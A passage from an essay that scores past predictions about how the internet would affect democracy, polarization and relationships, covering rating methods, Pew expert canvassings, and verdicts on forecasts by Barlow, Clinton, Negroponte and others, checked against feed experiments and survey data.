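| Natural experiment on whole communities | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Short trial that randomizes individuals | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Long trial that randomizes schools or towns | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.95 |

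Haidt and Rausch ask separately whether social media is safe for adolescents now and whether its spread in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness that followed. They answer no to the first question and yes to the second, but concede that present-day surveys and experiments alone cannot settle the second.

They ask readers to judge safety by the standard of a civil trial, whether a claim is probably true, because wrongly calling social media safe would be far worse than wrongly calling it dangerous. That standard is reasonable for choosing a policy, but a scorer should not use it, because how bad an error would be doesn't affect whether a prediction came true. A claim that is 55% likely should get 0.55 whichever side made it.

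### Raters, fractions and hindsight

A **fractional verdict** is a number between 0 and 1 for a prediction that is neither clearly true nor clearly false. The scorer should record the reason for it, for example that the prediction was partly right, as when group membership rose by three points instead of the predicted five, or that two good surveys disagree. A prediction that is too vague to judge should get no number, since 0.5 would count it as half right.

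Ratings of Kurzweil's predictions varied widely depending on who judged them. Armstrong asked volunteers to rate the statements as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. According to a companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil*, each volunteer got the 172 statements in a separate random order, so that fatigue would not affect the same statements for everyone. Nine people finished some or all of the task, and 42% of their ratings were true or weakly true. For a second group, recruited through another website, the figure was 30%. Kurzweil's own reviews gave 94% (102 of 108) and 86% (127 of 147).

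All of these raters knew whose predictions they were judging. It would be better to give at least three raters only the rewritten question and the evidence, without the author's name, the camp or the original sentence, because its tone often reveals the camp. A commenter on *Kurzweil's predictions* suggested also showing some raters "Technology X will be ubiquitous" and others "Technology X will not be ubiquitous." If 60% agree with the first and 55% with the second, the total is 115%, so some raters are agreeing with whichever statement they see.

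**Hindsight bias** is the tendency to think, once you know what happened, that it was predictable all along. It can lead a scorer who knows that polarization rose to choose the measure that shows the largest rise, and also to dismiss a good prediction as obvious. One of Armstrong's raters worried that the sentence on local roads seemed trivially true only in hindsight.

Scorers already know what happened over the past twenty years, so they need records made at the time to guard against hindsight. They can favor measures that existed when the prediction was made, and use earlier data to decide how large a change the prediction requires. The best way to judge a prediction's difficulty is to compare it with what other people were predicting then, or with a simple extension of the existing trend. In a scoring exercise described on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, scorers rated how far each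 prediction departed from the conventional wisdom of its day, but they had to guess.

Such rules can change the conclusion. According to *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, the writer Dan Luu disputes Karnofsky's view of futurists and argues their record is quite bad. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu scores the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and leaves John Naisbitt's predictions unscored because they are too vague. Without these rules, a reader can't tell whether two scorers disagree about the futurists or about how to score them.

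Verdicts should carry a date, because evidence improves. If better data about 2014 appear in 2030, the scorer should revise the verdict, keep the old one on file and give the reason. But if group membership rose in 2022, the prediction about 2014 is still wrong, and the later rise belongs to a new question. Reviewing every verdict on a fixed schedule is fairer than reopening only those that draw complaints, which would give most of the corrections to whichever side complains most.

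### Two questions from 2010 that cannot be scored

In the 2009–10 canvassing, respondents chose between two statements based on Nicholas Carr's 2008 *Atlantic* article "Is Google Making Us Stupid?", which argued that skimming web pages was eroding the capacity for concentration and deep reading. The first said that by 2020 the internet would have enhanced human intelligence, that people with access to more information would become smarter and make better choices, and that Carr was wrong. The second said that the internet would not have enhanced intelligence, that it "could even be lowering" the IQs of most heavy users, and that Carr was right. Among the long-standing participants, 81% chose the first and 16% the second.

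Both statements give a date, 2020, but no country, size of change or measure. The first is about "people" and the second is about "most people who use it a lot", so average intelligence could rise while heavy users' IQs fell. The claim that internet use "could even be lowering" IQs is practically impossible to disprove. Carr had written about attention, which neither statement describes. In Anderson and Rainie's *Does Google Make Us Stupid?*, he says he feels "compelled to agree with myself," then adds that average IQ scores alone will not capture the effect. Stephen Downes of Canada's National Research Council objected to treating intelligence as a single thing, since people might get worse at memorising and better at evaluating information.

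When Vogels and colleagues revisited the question in 2020, they conceded that intelligence has no standard definition and that IQ tests have racial and cultural biases. They cited a 2019 research overview that supported Carr on attention and his critic Jamais Cascio on the internet's power to take people beyond what they have learned. They then interviewed both men. As one would expect of someone assessing his own argument, Carr said that research had given it "broad new support."

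A scorer could write a question that has a clear answer. The OECD's PISA programme tests the reading of 15-year-olds, so the question could be whether the average score across the OECD's mostly rich member countries was at least ten points higher in 2018 than in 2009. But nobody in the canvassing forecast PISA scores. Some of the 81% may have been thinking of test results, and others of finding facts quickly or choosing a better mortgage. The item has to stay in the collection, coded "cannot be scored," and neither camp gets credit for it.

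The item on social relations fails differently, because each of the 895 respondents made a separate prediction about their own relationships that only they can resolve. According to Pew Research Center, 85% agreed that in 2020, looking back on their friendships, marriage and other relationships, they would see that the internet had "mostly been a positive force on my social world," while 14% chose "negative" instead.

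The organisers could have asked all 895 respondents again in 2020 and compared each person's answer with the earlier one, but the 2020 look-back did not include this item. Even if it had, the people who replied might not have been typical, and those who had publicly praised the internet would have had a reason to stay consistent. If everyone had replied, the results would still have described only people who cared enough about the internet to join the survey, half of whom had been online since 1992 or earlier. The statement also said that all this would "only grow more true in the future," which has no end date. A scorer who wants to know how the internet affected relationships needs a new question about the general public, which the section on mental health and relationships covers.

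### Why an agreement share is not a probability

If 85% of experts agree with a prediction, that doesn't mean they give it an 85% chance of coming true, because people who agree don't say how sure they are. Suppose 32 of 100 experts agree with a statement. If those 32 give it a 55% chance of coming true and the other 68 give it 45%, the average forecast is 48%. If the 32 give it 95% and the others give it 5%, the average is 34%.

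People who agree with a prediction may not expect it to come true. Pew says that many respondents in 2009–10 voted for one scenario and then explained that both were likely to some degree, or that they would have preferred an outcome not on offer. It also says that the surveys "are not meant to imply any type of futures forecast." Reports of the results were less careful, and treated votes on a statement about intelligence in 2020 as beliefs about the present. In the organisers' press release, Pew Research Center's *Is Google making us stupid?*, Anderson said that three in four experts believed internet use "enhances and augments human intelligence." CBS News' *Experts Say Google Does Not Make Us Stupid* reported that most of the experts believed using the search engine "is making us smarter."

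The 2004 survey is more informative because respondents could also challenge a prediction, either because they rejected its thrust or because they disliked the wording. On the politics statement, 32% agreed, 37% disagreed, 13% challenged it and 18% did not respond. Support was therefore 32% of everyone surveyed, 39% of those who gave any answer, or 46% of those who agreed or disagreed. Fox and colleagues wrote that half the respondents "disagreed with or disputed" the prediction, which counts the challengers as opponents, although some of them may have objected only to the wording.

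The column also helps identify badly built statements. The most challenged statement, at 27%, was that the internet would greatly enlarge people's social networks *and* that this would enhance trust in society. Many respondents accepted the first half but thought the second did not follow. For the other thirteen statements, the share was between 7% and 15%.

A prediction can be vaguely worded even if few respondents challenge it. Only 7% challenged the prediction of at least one "devastating" attack on the internet or the power grid within ten years, and 66% agreed with it. But the security writer Simson Garfinkel replied that such attacks already happened every 6 to 12 months, unless the question meant loss of life, while the science writer Fred Hapgood thought a full day without the internet was impossible. Respondents who chose their own meaning had no reason to challenge the wording,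 so the 66% may combine forecasts of quite different events.

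## Predictions about democracy and what happened

The boldest predictions about democracy came from optimists, who said governments would be unable to control the internet. Pessimists were usually more careful. The best known of them warned that citizens could sort themselves into like-minded groups, and later writers restated this as a prediction that they would. Scorers therefore have to check the original wording of predictions from both camps.

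### Promises that governments would lose control

In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told the governments of the industrial world that they had no sovereignty online. He e-mailed the text from Davos just after President Clinton signed a telecommunications law that penalised indecent language online. Most of it is protest, which can't be scored as a prediction, but it also contains a forecast. Barlow wrote that the "guard posts" China, Germany, France, Russia, Singapore, Italy and the United States were putting up against liberty online might hold for a short time but "will not work" in a world that would soon be "blanketed in bit-bearing media."

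Digital media did spread around the world, as Barlow predicted in 1996, but most of the important government controls on the internet are still in place. China has blocked Facebook and Twitter since 2009, and Russia has blocked Facebook and Instagram since 2022. The Supreme Court, rather than technology, ended the American indecency rules in 1997. A fair score for the prediction is 0.2. According to Wired's *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (2016), Barlow still thought the internet was moving towards independence in the long run. That claim has no end date, and it is weaker than his 1996 prediction, which included the word "soon".

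Nicholas Negroponte expected nations to matter less. Elon University records a 1995 magazine column in which he wrote that the nation-state "may go away," which is compatible with any outcome. In his book of the same year, he expected governments to be both larger and smaller in 50 years' time, which can't be checked until 2045. The prediction people quote against him is from 1997, when CNN reported him as saying that children twenty years later would not know what nationalism was. By 2017, the British had voted to leave the European Union and Donald Trump had become president on the slogan "America First." Negroponte had already conceded the point in a 2013 talk, in which he called nationalism "the biggest disease on the planet," according to a summary by the Long Now Foundation. The verdict on the 1997 prediction is 0.

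Lombardo (1999) reported in *In China, Net Guru Praises "Disrespect for Authority"* that Negroponte also expected 10 million Chinese internet users by the end of 2000, and thought China would have to accept disrespect for authority to become a digital society. His user forecast was too low, since official Chinese figures put the total at about 22.5 million. He was wrong about disrespect for authority, because more than a billion people in China are now online under a government that punishes it.

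In *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, a speech given on 8 March, Clinton (2000) made the widely quoted remark that China's attempt to crack down on the internet was like trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall." He predicted that in the new century liberty would spread "by cell phone and cable modem," and that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably" go together.

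People rarely quote the rest of Clinton's speech, which asked Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations. He said that joining the World Trade Organization would not make China free overnight or guarantee political reform, but claimed that it would move China "faster and further in the right direction" than rejection would. We can't check that comparison because Congress approved the trade status, so we can't observe what would have happened if it had refused. The Jell-O remark, his forecast that China's control of the internet would fail, is much easier to score. Freedom House, a Washington research group that rates countries' liberties, gave China's internet 9 points out of 100 in 2024, tied with Myanmar for the lowest score. Clinton's forecast scores 0.1 rather than 0 because some people in China still get past the filters with special software. Critics doubted him at the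 time. An article in The Nation from around 2001 criticized him for viewing the future through a "rose-colored lens."

Clinton may still have been partly right that uncensored information would change minds. In a 2019 study, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Nearly half of those with access never used it, and access alone changed little. But when the researchers also encouraged students to visit foreign news sites for a few months, the students kept reading after the encouragement stopped and came to trust the government less. Clinton's mistake was to assume that people would look for uncensored information and that the government would not manage to make it inconvenient to find.

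### The Arab Spring, scored on two dates

Two opposed accounts of how the internet affects dictatorships came out in January 2011. Clay Shirky, an internet writer who taught at New York University, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that social media would help citizens organise, and that the political effects would take years or decades to appear. Evgeny Morozov, a Belarusian-born critic, argued in *The Net Delusion* that authoritarian governments would use the same tools for censorship, propaganda and surveillance. Protesters drove out Tunisia's president that month and Egypt's in February.

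For a few months, the optimists seemed to be right. In a conversation with Karpf and Miller published by the Social Science Research Council, communication scholar Sarah Jackson recalls that Malcolm Gladwell argued in 2010 that the internet could not bring about significant social change, and says that the Arab Spring undermined his argument within five months. She also faults the Western optimists who then credited the internet with the revolutions for ignoring decades of organising by people who mostly had no Wi-Fi.

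The date chosen for scoring matters as much here as it did for the telephone newspaper. In Egypt the army removed the elected president in 2013, and in Tunisia the president suspended parliament in 2021. A judge in March 2011 would have marked Gladwell wrong, while a judge today would say that social media helped bring people onto the streets but did little to keep the new governments in place. Shirky allowed for a long wait but gave no date or measure, so his prediction counts as "cannot be scored."

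Morozov's outcome claim gets 0.95, but it was an easy prediction because Iran's government had already used photographs posted online to identify protesters in 2009. The evidence is mixed on his larger argument that the internet might leave dictators better off than they would otherwise have been. David Karpf, a political communication scholar, thinks optimists so often missed this possibility because people who predict technology's effects seldom ask how those who already hold power will respond.

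In 2004, Bob Metcalfe predicted that governments worldwide would "tend toward democracy" because of the internet. The V-Dem Institute, which rates countries with the help of thousands of experts, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies. Freedom House found that rights and liberties declined in 60 countries during 2024 and improved in 34, the nineteenth year in a row in which declines were more common. Metcalfe's forecast scores 0.1.

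These figures don't show that the internet harmed democracy. Freedom House's run of declines began in 2006, the year Facebook opened to the general public, but much else was happening at the time. A trend alone isn't enough to establish cause under the limits set out in "Turning a vague prediction into a question with an answer."

### Warnings that citizens would sort themselves

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1996), in *Electronic Communities*, asked whether cheaper communication would produce a "global village" or "cyberbalkans," meaning groups as divided as the peoples of a mountainous region. In their model, each person starts with one type of knowledge and learns from a limited number of contacts. They measured the similarity of two people by the cosine of the angle between their knowledge profiles, which is 1 if the profiles match and 0 if they have nothing in common.

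The 1997 version by Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson has an example with twelve people, four of each of three types. If nobody communicates, only people of the same type resemble each other. Same-type pairs are 18 of the 66 possible pairs, so the average similarity is 18/66, or 0.27. If everyone can talk to everyone without limit, the average rises to 1, which is the global village.

Next they limit people's attention and assume that people prefer their own type. While distance confines people to small mixed neighbourhoods, the average similarity is 0.77. Once people can reach the whole world, they drop their neighbours and regroup by type, and the average falls back to 0.27. A second index, which measures how little the membership of different communities overlaps, rises from 0.35 to its maximum of 1. This result requires only that people want a less varied group than the one they find nearby.

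Both men said that connectivity need not divide people, and that the same technology would bring people together if they preferred variety. Their paper is among the best analyses from the 1990s, but it gives no probability for either result and so contains no forecast to score. A later judge can still check whether people preferred to associate with a narrower range of others once they had the choice.

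Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, made the same worry famous in his 2001 book *Republic.com*. He opened an article that year in *Democracy and the Internet* (Sunstein, 2001) by granting that the internet is in many ways a wonderful development for democracy. He later said that he had described what could happen, not what would, and he added an afterword to the paperback edition calling the internet good for democracy on balance. Others left out this qualification when they repeated the argument. *Loyal to 'The Daily Me'* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of the second edition, reports him as believing that users "will selectively filter the web." Scoring the reviewer's sentence as Sunstein's prediction would mean scoring a firmer claim than the one he said he made.

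In *Shaking Hands*, the sociologist Michael Schudson accepted that choosing one's own media was a mixed blessing, but called Sunstein's concern "exaggerated." He argued that people also share experiences in everyday life, and that these were not declining.

Clifford Stoll was more broadly sceptical, writing in his *Newsweek* column of 27 February 1995 that no computer network "will change the way government works." Elon University's database quotes the same passage as saying "The truth is no online database will replace your daily newspaper," while Tait has "The truth in no online database." The difference is probably a typing error and doesn't affect the claim about government, but it shows why scorers should record which text they used.

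If "the way government works" refers to constitutions, parliaments and courts, Stoll was arguably right, since Congress still passes laws by much the same procedure as in 1995. If it also covers how governments deal with the public, he was wrong, because people now file taxes, apply for benefits and renew licences online. The broader meaning is closer to the ordinary one, so Stoll gets 0.2. The experts whom Fox and colleagues surveyed in 2004 expected a lot of change in politics and government. Their average rating was 7.39 on a scale from 1 (none) to 10 (radical), compared with 8.46 for news and publishing and 4.69 for religion.

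Sceptics did better on world peace. In August 2000 *The Economist* ran an article, summarised in Techdirt's *What the Internet Cannot Do*, that doubted the internet would bring peace or end inequality. Its doubt about peace scores 1, given the war in Ukraine.

### Five statements from 2004

The statements in the 2004 canvassing were predictions for 2014. Pew's organisers wrote them, so each respondent's camp depends on whether they agreed with them.

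| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed | Challenged it | Did not respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More arrests based on surveillance through networked devices, in democracies and authoritarian states | 59% | 15% | 8% | 17% |
| Groups of zealots will solidify and grow as personal networks flourish online | 48% | 22% | 11% | 19% |
| Civic involvement will increase substantially thanks to the internet | 42% | 29% | 13% | 17% |
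| Most people will filter out opposing views, which will polarize politics and block consensus | 32% | 37% | 13% | 18% |
| Security concerns solved, most American votes cast online, and higher turnout as a result | 32% | 35% | 15% | 18% |

The prediction about **online voting** is the simplest to judge. By 2014 about 30 American states and the District of Columbia accepted ballots by fax, e-mail or web portal from overseas and military voters, but almost everyone else voted on paper or on a machine at a polling place. The security concerns are still unsolved. Only about 36% of eligible voters took part that year, the lowest share in a midterm election since the 1940s. All three parts of the prediction failed, so it scores 0. The idea was not absurd, since just over half of Estonia's voters cast their ballots online in 2023, but the prediction was about the United States in 2014.

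The **surveillance** statement had the most support, and it came true. Police forces don't usually report what kind of evidence led to each arrest, so the nearest substitute is the number of requests for data. American mobile phone companies told Congress that they had answered about 1.3 million law enforcement requests for customer information in 2011. Many of these requests had nothing to do with location, and many led to no arrest. But few people carried a device that logged their movements in 2004, and most adults in rich countries did by 2014, so arrests based on such data almost certainly increased. The verdict is 0.9. No separate causal verdict is needed, because an arrest based on phone records can't happen without the phone.

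The verdict on **zealots** depends on which groups one counts. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, listed 762 hate groups in the United States in 2004 and 784 in 2014, a 3% increase, although the number passed 1,000 in between. Its separate list of anti-government groups grew from 149 in 2008 to 874 in 2014. Abroad, Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014 and recruited foreigners online. Most measures rose but one barely moved, so the outcome gets 0.75. It is less clear whether online networks were responsible, because the surge in American anti-government groups began in 2009, just after a financial crash and the election of Barack Obama, so the causal claim gets 0.5.

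**Civic involvement** probably fell. The question proposed earlier was whether group membership rose by at least five percentage points. A good substitute is volunteering for an organisation, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics measured the same way every year. The rate fell from 28.8% in 2004 to 25.3% in 2014. The verdict is 0.1 rather than 0 because the survey missed some kinds of involvement, such as organising through Facebook groups. The internet may still have raised involvement while other changes lowered it by more, but a prediction of a substantial increase should not get credit for that.

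### Did most people filter?

Evidence on the **filtering** statement was available before the canvassing closed. In *The internet and democratic debate*, Horrigan, Garrett and Resnick (2004) surveyed 1,510 American adults by telephone in June and July of that year, 1,036 of them internet users. The researchers read out eight arguments about the presidential candidates, four in favour of George W. Bush and four in favour of John Kerry, and asked which ones people had heard. Asking people directly whether they avoid opposing views would have encouraged them to give answers that made them look good.

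The average was 5.2 out of eight. Internet users had heard more of the arguments against their own side than non-users had, even when the researchers compared people with similar education, age and interest in politics. Among those who preferred one of the candidates, 43% had heard many arguments on both sides. Another 29%, about two-thirds of them Bush supporters, knew mainly the arguments for their own candidate, the pattern the pessimists feared. But only 15% of Americans named the internet as a main source of campaign news, so the survey covers a period when it was an extra source for most people.

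Facebook researchers later studied about ten million American users who had stated their politics on their profiles. Between July 2014 and January 2015, more than a quarter of the hard news in those users' feeds came from the other side. That is a lot, given the prediction that most people would filter out challenging information by 2014. Many people also read no political news online, or went to large general sites. In the prediction's favor, most of the hard news in the feeds studied did not come from the other side, and people who state their politics on Facebook had more agreeable feeds in later years. During the 2020 election, the typical American user got about half of what they saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and about 15% from opposed ones. The verdict is 0.25.

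The other two outcomes in the statement score higher. American partisans' dislike of the other party was growing before the internet and has continued to grow. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one, on the 0-to-100 "feeling thermometer" described earlier, has widened by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. That would add about six degrees between 2004 and 2014. This outcome gets 0.95 instead of a higher score because the thermometer may not capture the tone of debate. Consensus also became harder to find. Congress passed 498 laws in 2003–04 and 296 in 2013–14, a fall of about 40%. This outcome gets 0.7 because many of those laws were minor, and the question was about major laws with support in both parties.

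The three outcomes average 0.63 with equal weights. The claim that filtering caused the other two is void, because most people were not filtering. The 37% of experts who disagreed were right about what people would do online, though some must have been surprised by how bitter politics became anyway.

### Did social media cause the polarization?

Besides filtering what people see, social media may polarize them by showing them their opponents at their worst. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest review of the evidence and covers 496 articles linking digital media use to political behaviour and attitudes. Digital media use was associated with more political participation and information consumption, and these benefits often appeared in autocracies and emerging democracies. It was also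 associated with falling political trust and more populism and polarization, and these associations were stronger in established democracies.

This pattern helps explain why both camps feel vindicated. Optimists in the 1990s were mostly thinking about people under censorship, who have the most to gain from another source of news, while pessimists like Sunstein were thinking about Americans. But more political participation doesn't end an autocracy by itself.

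In 2025 Ziqian Xia, Jinquan Ye and Ramit Debnath repeated the review with studies published up to March 2024 and reached the same conclusions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement, *The evidence is piling up*, said in a heading that digital media "threatens democracy." But in the same announcement Lisa Oswald, who co-led the original review, called the growing evidence correlative and said that researchers urgently need to find out what causes what. The replication used the same method, so it rules out a mistake in the original count but not a bias in the kind of studies people publish. Because the evidence is correlational, the verdict on causation is limited to between 0.4 and 0.6.

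Two comparisons by the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro support the sceptics. In 2017 they reported that polarization in the United States had grown most among older people, who use the internet and social media least. They then compared twelve rich countries over about four decades and found that dislike of opposing parties had risen in six, fastest in the United States, and fallen in the other six, although all twelve went online. Stray and colleagues, however, cite work showing long-term increases in other countries as well. The two accounts can both be true if they cover different countries, but anyone who thinks social media is the main cause still has to explain why dislike fell in six of the twelve. A pessimist can answer the 2017 finding by arguing that older Americans get the anger secondhand, from cable news and politicians who now follow what spreads online.

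#### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

Randomized trials avoid many of these problems. Around the 2020 presidential election, academics and researchers at Meta changed the feeds of consenting users for three months. One trial replaced the algorithm's ranking with a chronological feed, another removed reshared posts from Facebook, and a third showed people less content from like-minded sources. Each involved about 23,000 Facebook users, and the chronological trial also had about 21,000 on Instagram.

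Dean Eckles, a researcher who worked for Facebook between 2010 and 2017, wrote down his forecasts before he saw the results and then scored them publicly in *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (Eckles, 2023). He guessed that no effect on a survey answer would exceed 0.02 standard deviations. (A shift of 0.03 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th to about the 51st percentile.) Most of his guesses fell within the researchers' margins of error. However, he expected removing reshares to reduce affective polarization by 0.02 standard deviations, and the result was between a fall of 0.005 and a rise of 0.030. He was less accurate about behaviour, guessing that chronological feeds would cut the time people spent on Facebook by 8% when they cut it by 21%.

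Three large changes to the feed barely changed people's political attitudes, and sceptics read this as strong evidence in the algorithm's defence. But Eckles points out that the standard errors were 0.01 or more. A trial generally has a good chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 2.8 times the standard error, which here means at least about 0.028. Eckles had expected smaller effects, and thought beforehand that the trials would have difficulty detecting them.

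Much depends on whether small effects add up. If a feed raised polarization by 0.02 every three months, the total after ten years would be 0.8, which is huge, but if the increase happened only once, the total would still be 0.02. A three-month trial can't distinguish these cases. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues also objected to the comparison itself, pointing out in *Science* that Facebook had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election in a way that reduced unreliable news, so the control group was not seeing a normal feed.

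#### Changing feeds without the platform's help

Later researchers tested rankings that no platform uses, mostly through browser extensions that rearrange posts on the user's own screen. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that researchers outside the companies usually can't alter the platform itself, and that companies rarely disclose the experiments they run on their users.

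| Experiment | What changed | People and length | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological feed, no reshares, or fewer like-minded sources | About 23,000 Facebook users in each trial, three months | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X, 2024 | Extension moved hostile partisan posts down the feed | 1,256 people, ten days | Gap between the parties' ratings narrowed by 2.1 degrees |
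| Gauthier and colleagues, X, 2023 | Users switched between the algorithmic and chronological feeds | About 5,000 people, seven weeks | None detected |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 2024–25 | Extension applied one of five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X | 9,386 people, six months | Gap narrowed by about 1.5 degrees |

Germain Gauthier and colleagues did find an effect on opinions. People they moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted towards conservative positions on several issues, such as the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. People they moved the other way did not shift back. This is an example of the problem with reduction experiments, that stopping exposure does not necessarily undo its effects.

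The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is the longest of the four. Its test ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through a presidential election. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to propose rankings, had experts judge the entries, and tested three of them alongside two of their own. Some of the five rankings moved up posts that a language model or classifier rated as likely to bridge divides, one replaced political posts with others that challenged party stereotypes, and one added reliable news matched to the user's interests.

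The five rankings reduced polarization by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. The narrowing of 1.5 degrees would undo about two and a half years of the trend, at 0.6 degrees a year. People spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X and slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit. The rankings had no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the researchers analysed 9,386, and the last survey drew only 3,739 responses. They found no sign that people dropped out of the treatment and control groups for different reasons. The sample leaned Democratic (62%), and the extension did not work on phones, where many people do most of their scrolling. The researchers think a platform that adopted these rankings for everybody would see a larger effect, because people's friends and the people writing the posts would respond as well.

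This is the pessimists' best evidence yet that feeds influence how much partisans dislike each other. It doesn't show that the ordinary feed caused the dislike, because adding good news to a feed might help even if the feed had done no damage. The trial is also evidence against the idea that effects accumulate. Six months of new rankings moved the thermometer by 1.5 degrees, while ten days on X moved it by 2.1. The rankings were different, so the comparison is rough, but if effects built up steadily, the six-month figure should be much larger.

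The claim that social media contributed *substantially* to American polarization gets a score of 0.4. These short trials on individuals can only support a score between 0.3 and 0.7. The score is in the lower half of that range because most of the trials found no effect, polarization began rising long before Facebook, and it fell in half of the twelve countries. A weaker claim, that social media contributed at least a little, would get about 0.65.

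### A forecast that falls due in 2030

For *Many Experts Say Digital Disruption Will Hurt Democracy*, Anderson and Rainie (2020) asked 979 respondents in the summer of 2019 how technology would affect "core aspects of democracy and democratic representation" by 2030. Of these, 49% expected it mostly to weaken them, 33% expected it mostly to strengthen them, and 18% expected little change. Brad Templeton, a former president of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said that past analysis had underestimated the threats. Paul Saffo, a forecaster who expected technology to help in the end, warned that the next five to seven years would "not be fun." By his estimate, that period should be ending at about the time of writing.

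Scorers should wait until 2030 to resolve this question, but they should fix the criterion now, while the answer is unknown. They could measure the outcome by comparing the population-weighted average score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index with its 2019 level. They also have to decide how small a movement counts as little change, because a wide band would almost guarantee that the sceptics are scored as right, and a narrow one would make that almost impossible. One defensible choice is the index's typical movement over eleven-year periods before 2019. The respondents were asked what technology would do, so a fall in the index would confirm the pessimists' claim that democracy would weaken, but not that technology would be the cause.

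### The verdicts

In the table, "nothing to explain" means the predicted change did not happen, so there is no causal verdict. The 2004 statements appear under the camp of the people who agreed with them.

| Prediction | Camp | Outcome verdict | Causal verdict | Reason | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow, 1996: guard posts online will soon fail | Optimist | 0.2 | Nothing to explain | China's and Russia's controls have held, while an American law fell in court | The collapse of China's controls, though it would come too late for "soon" |
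| Negroponte, 1997: children will not know what nationalism is | Optimist | 0 | Nothing to explain | Nationalist politics was strong in 2017 | Nothing plausible |
| Clinton, 2000: China's attempt to control the internet will fail | Optimist | 0.1 | Nothing to explain | China's internet is among the least free in the world | Proof that most users in China routinely evade the filters |
| Metcalfe, 2004: governments will tend toward democracy | Optimist | 0.1 | Nothing to explain | Autocracies outnumbered democracies in 2024 | A long reversal of the trend, scored as a new question |
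| Shirky, 2011: social media will strengthen citizens over decades | Optimist | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | No date or measure | A criterion that Shirky accepted |
| Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 1996: connectivity can divide people | Pessimist | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | A conditional model with no probability | Nothing, since they did not forecast either result |
| Sunstein, 2001: people could filter themselves into echo chambers | Pessimist | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | He described a danger | An early text in which he says it will happen |
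| Morozov, 2011: authoritarian governments will exploit the internet | Pessimist | 0.95 | 0.5 for the claim that it leaves them stronger | They do exploit it, but participation often rises too | Natural experiments on internet access in several autocracies |
| Stoll, 1995: no network will change the way government works | Sceptic | 0.2 | Nothing to explain | Governments deal with the public online | A narrower meaning, confined to constitutions |
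| *The Economist*, 2000: the internet will not bring world peace | Sceptic | 1 | None made | Wars continue | Nothing plausible |
| 2004: more arrests from device surveillance | Pessimist | 0.9 | Part of the outcome | Police use of phone data grew enormously | A count of arrests showing no increase |
| 2004: zealot groups will grow | Pessimist | 0.75 | 0.5 | Most counts rose, but hate groups by only 3% | Membership figures in place of counts of groups |
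| 2004: civic involvement will increase substantially | Optimist | 0.1 | Nothing to explain | Volunteering fell | A membership survey showing a rise of five points |
| 2004: most people will filter out opposing views | Pessimist | 0.25 | None made | More than a quarter of the hard news in the feeds studied was from the other side | Browsing data for 2014 from a representative sample |
| 2004: politics will be more polarized | Pessimist | 0.95 | Void for filtering, 0.4 for social media as a substantial cause | The gap widened, but most feed trials found no effect | A trial of a year or more that changes the feeds of whole communities |
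| 2004: consensus will be difficult or impossible | Pessimist | 0.7 | Void | Congress passed about 40% fewer laws | A count restricted to major laws with support in both parties |
| 2004: most American votes will be cast online | Optimist | 0 | Nothing to explain | Almost nobody could vote online | Nothing |
| 2019: technology will weaken democracy by 2030 | Pessimist | Not due | Not due | Resolves in 2030 | – |

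## Predictions about mental health and relationships, and what happened

Some of the pessimists who wrote about loneliness and depression had data, whereas those who wrote about democracy mostly argued from principle. One team studied the same families again three years later to check whether its warning still held.

### Early warnings about isolation and addiction

In 1998 Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published "Internet Paradox," a study of 169 people in Pittsburgh during their first year or two online. The researchers had given their households a computer and an internet connection. People who used the internet more went on to talk less with their families, keep up with slightly fewer friends, and become slightly lonelier and more depressed. The team called this a paradox because people mostly used the internet to communicate, and communicating usually makes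 people feel better.

In 2002 the team reported that the harmful effects had largely disappeared among 208 people from the same project. In a new sample of 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television, heavier internet users generally did better, although introverts and people with little support did worse. The 1998 warning gets a score of 0.2.

The large rise in teenage depression in the 2010s doesn't justify raising that score. Even if internet use contributed to it, the warning was about a different kind of use. Kraut's families were sending e-mails from a home computer, years before ranked feeds and smartphones. The team suggested that results had improved partly because more of people's friends and relatives had come online.

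Norman Nie and Lutz Erbring of Stanford University surveyed about 4,100 American adults for a report published in 2000. About one in eight regular internet users said they were spending less time with family and friends. Nie warned that the internet could be "the ultimate isolating technology," which, like Sunstein's warning, cannot be scored because it is only about what could happen. But he also described Americans as already moving towards dealing with each other mainly at a distance. That claim can be checked against time diaries, which show that Americans spent an average of 60 minutes a day with friends in person in 2003 and 34 minutes in 2019, before the pandemic cut the figure further. The outcome claim gets 0.85. The causal claim gets 0.5, because the evidence is a trend and a comparison between heavier and lighter users.

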